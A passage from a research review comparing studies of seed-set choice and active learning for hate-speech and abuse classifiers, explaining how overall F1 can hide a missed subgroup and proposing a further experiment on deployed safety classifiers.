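| Prabhu and colleagues | Equal classes | Random | Uncertainty | FastText, Naive Bayes | Overlap of selected texts | Small for FastText, often large for Naive Bayes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5% to 50% | Keyword or random | Mainly uncertainty | DistilRoBERTa, a linear model | F1 over both classes | None at 50%; random seed sets failed at 5% |
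| Ein-Dor and colleagues | At least 5% | Keyword | Several rules | BERT | Recall on the whole class | Recall rose from a keyword start |
| Phillips and colleagues | Common outcome | Random | Uncertainty | Logistic regression | Gaps in confidence | Moderate and lasting |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 22% of seed data | Public datasets | People writing examples | RoBERTa | Error rate, F1 | Many early errors corrected |

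Most of these results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Those that found little effect mainly compared seed sets that were all reasonably broad, or looked only at the target class as a whole. Silcock and Löwe completely removed known subgroups and then looked for them. Complete removal is harsher than most keyword searches, so their hate speech result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

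The studies disagree most sharply about least-confidence sampling. Kirk and colleagues found it the most efficient of the methods they tried, while Silcock and Löwe found it the worst on hate speech, although both used DistilRoBERTa. If Kirk and colleagues' F1 on harmless comments was about 0.98, their average of 0.855 in the 5% pool implies an F1 of about 0.73 on abuse. Silcock and Löwe's F1 on religious hate was 0.06. Explicit abuse at 5% is a much easier target than hate against religious groups at 1.3%. The seed set can't explain the low score, since the method did no better from a seed set that covered all the religions. Low prevalence alone can't explain it either, since the method didn't fail this way on the news topics, which were even rarer.

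### Why overall F1 can hide a missing subgroup

F1 can hide a failure on one subgroup, just as overall recall can. In terms of counts, it is:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + all harmful items)

Suppose a test set has 100 hateful comments, ten of them about Hindus. A classifier flags 100 comments as hateful, 80 of them correctly, and misses all ten about Hindus. Its F1 is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.80. If it also caught those ten with no new false alarms, its F1 would be 180 ÷ 210, or 0.86. Missing every hateful comment about one group therefore lowers F1 by six points, about as much as a slightly worse threshold might. Averaging with the F1 on harmless comments, as Kirk and colleagues do, roughly halves the difference.

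When precision is low, F1 can hide a classifier's failure on even a large subgroup. The omitted religions made up 57% of the target class in Silcock and Löwe's test set, yet DAL and random sampling had F1 scores of 0.16 and 0.13, neither significantly different from the best. DAL's classifier found far more of the hate, but both classifiers raised so many false alarms that the number of flags dominates the denominator of F1.

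### The experiment nobody has published

None of these studies used a deployed safety classifier. OpenAI's three-round experiment used production traffic, but it varied the selection rule and kept the same kind of seed data. The missing experiment would run one company's full labelling process several times with the same taxonomy, labellers and budget but different seed sets, such as keyword matches, academic data and examples written by a language model. At least one seed set would omit a known subgroup, and each seed set would be tested with several selection rules, including random sampling. The company would track recall and false positive rate for every subgroup after each round, and at the end retrain without the seed set.

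The experiments should use a current base model. DistilRoBERTa has 82 million parameters, and a guard model built on a much larger language model may already recognise hate against Hindus without labelled examples, which would make the gap matter less than it did for Silcock and Löwe. But a larger model could also learn the seed set's narrow definition of hate more thoroughly, so the result is hard to predict.

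The test set would take the most work. At a recall near 50%, the standard error is about six percentage points with 63 examples and 2.5 with 400. If a subgroup makes up 0.01% of traffic, a random sample would need about four million items to include 400 examples, so the company would have to find most of them through user reports, outside experts or people searching by hand.

A company could run a cheaper version by hiding the labels on its already-labelled production data and restarting the loop from different parts of it. But earlier classifiers helped choose that data, so any harm they all missed would also be missing from the replay.
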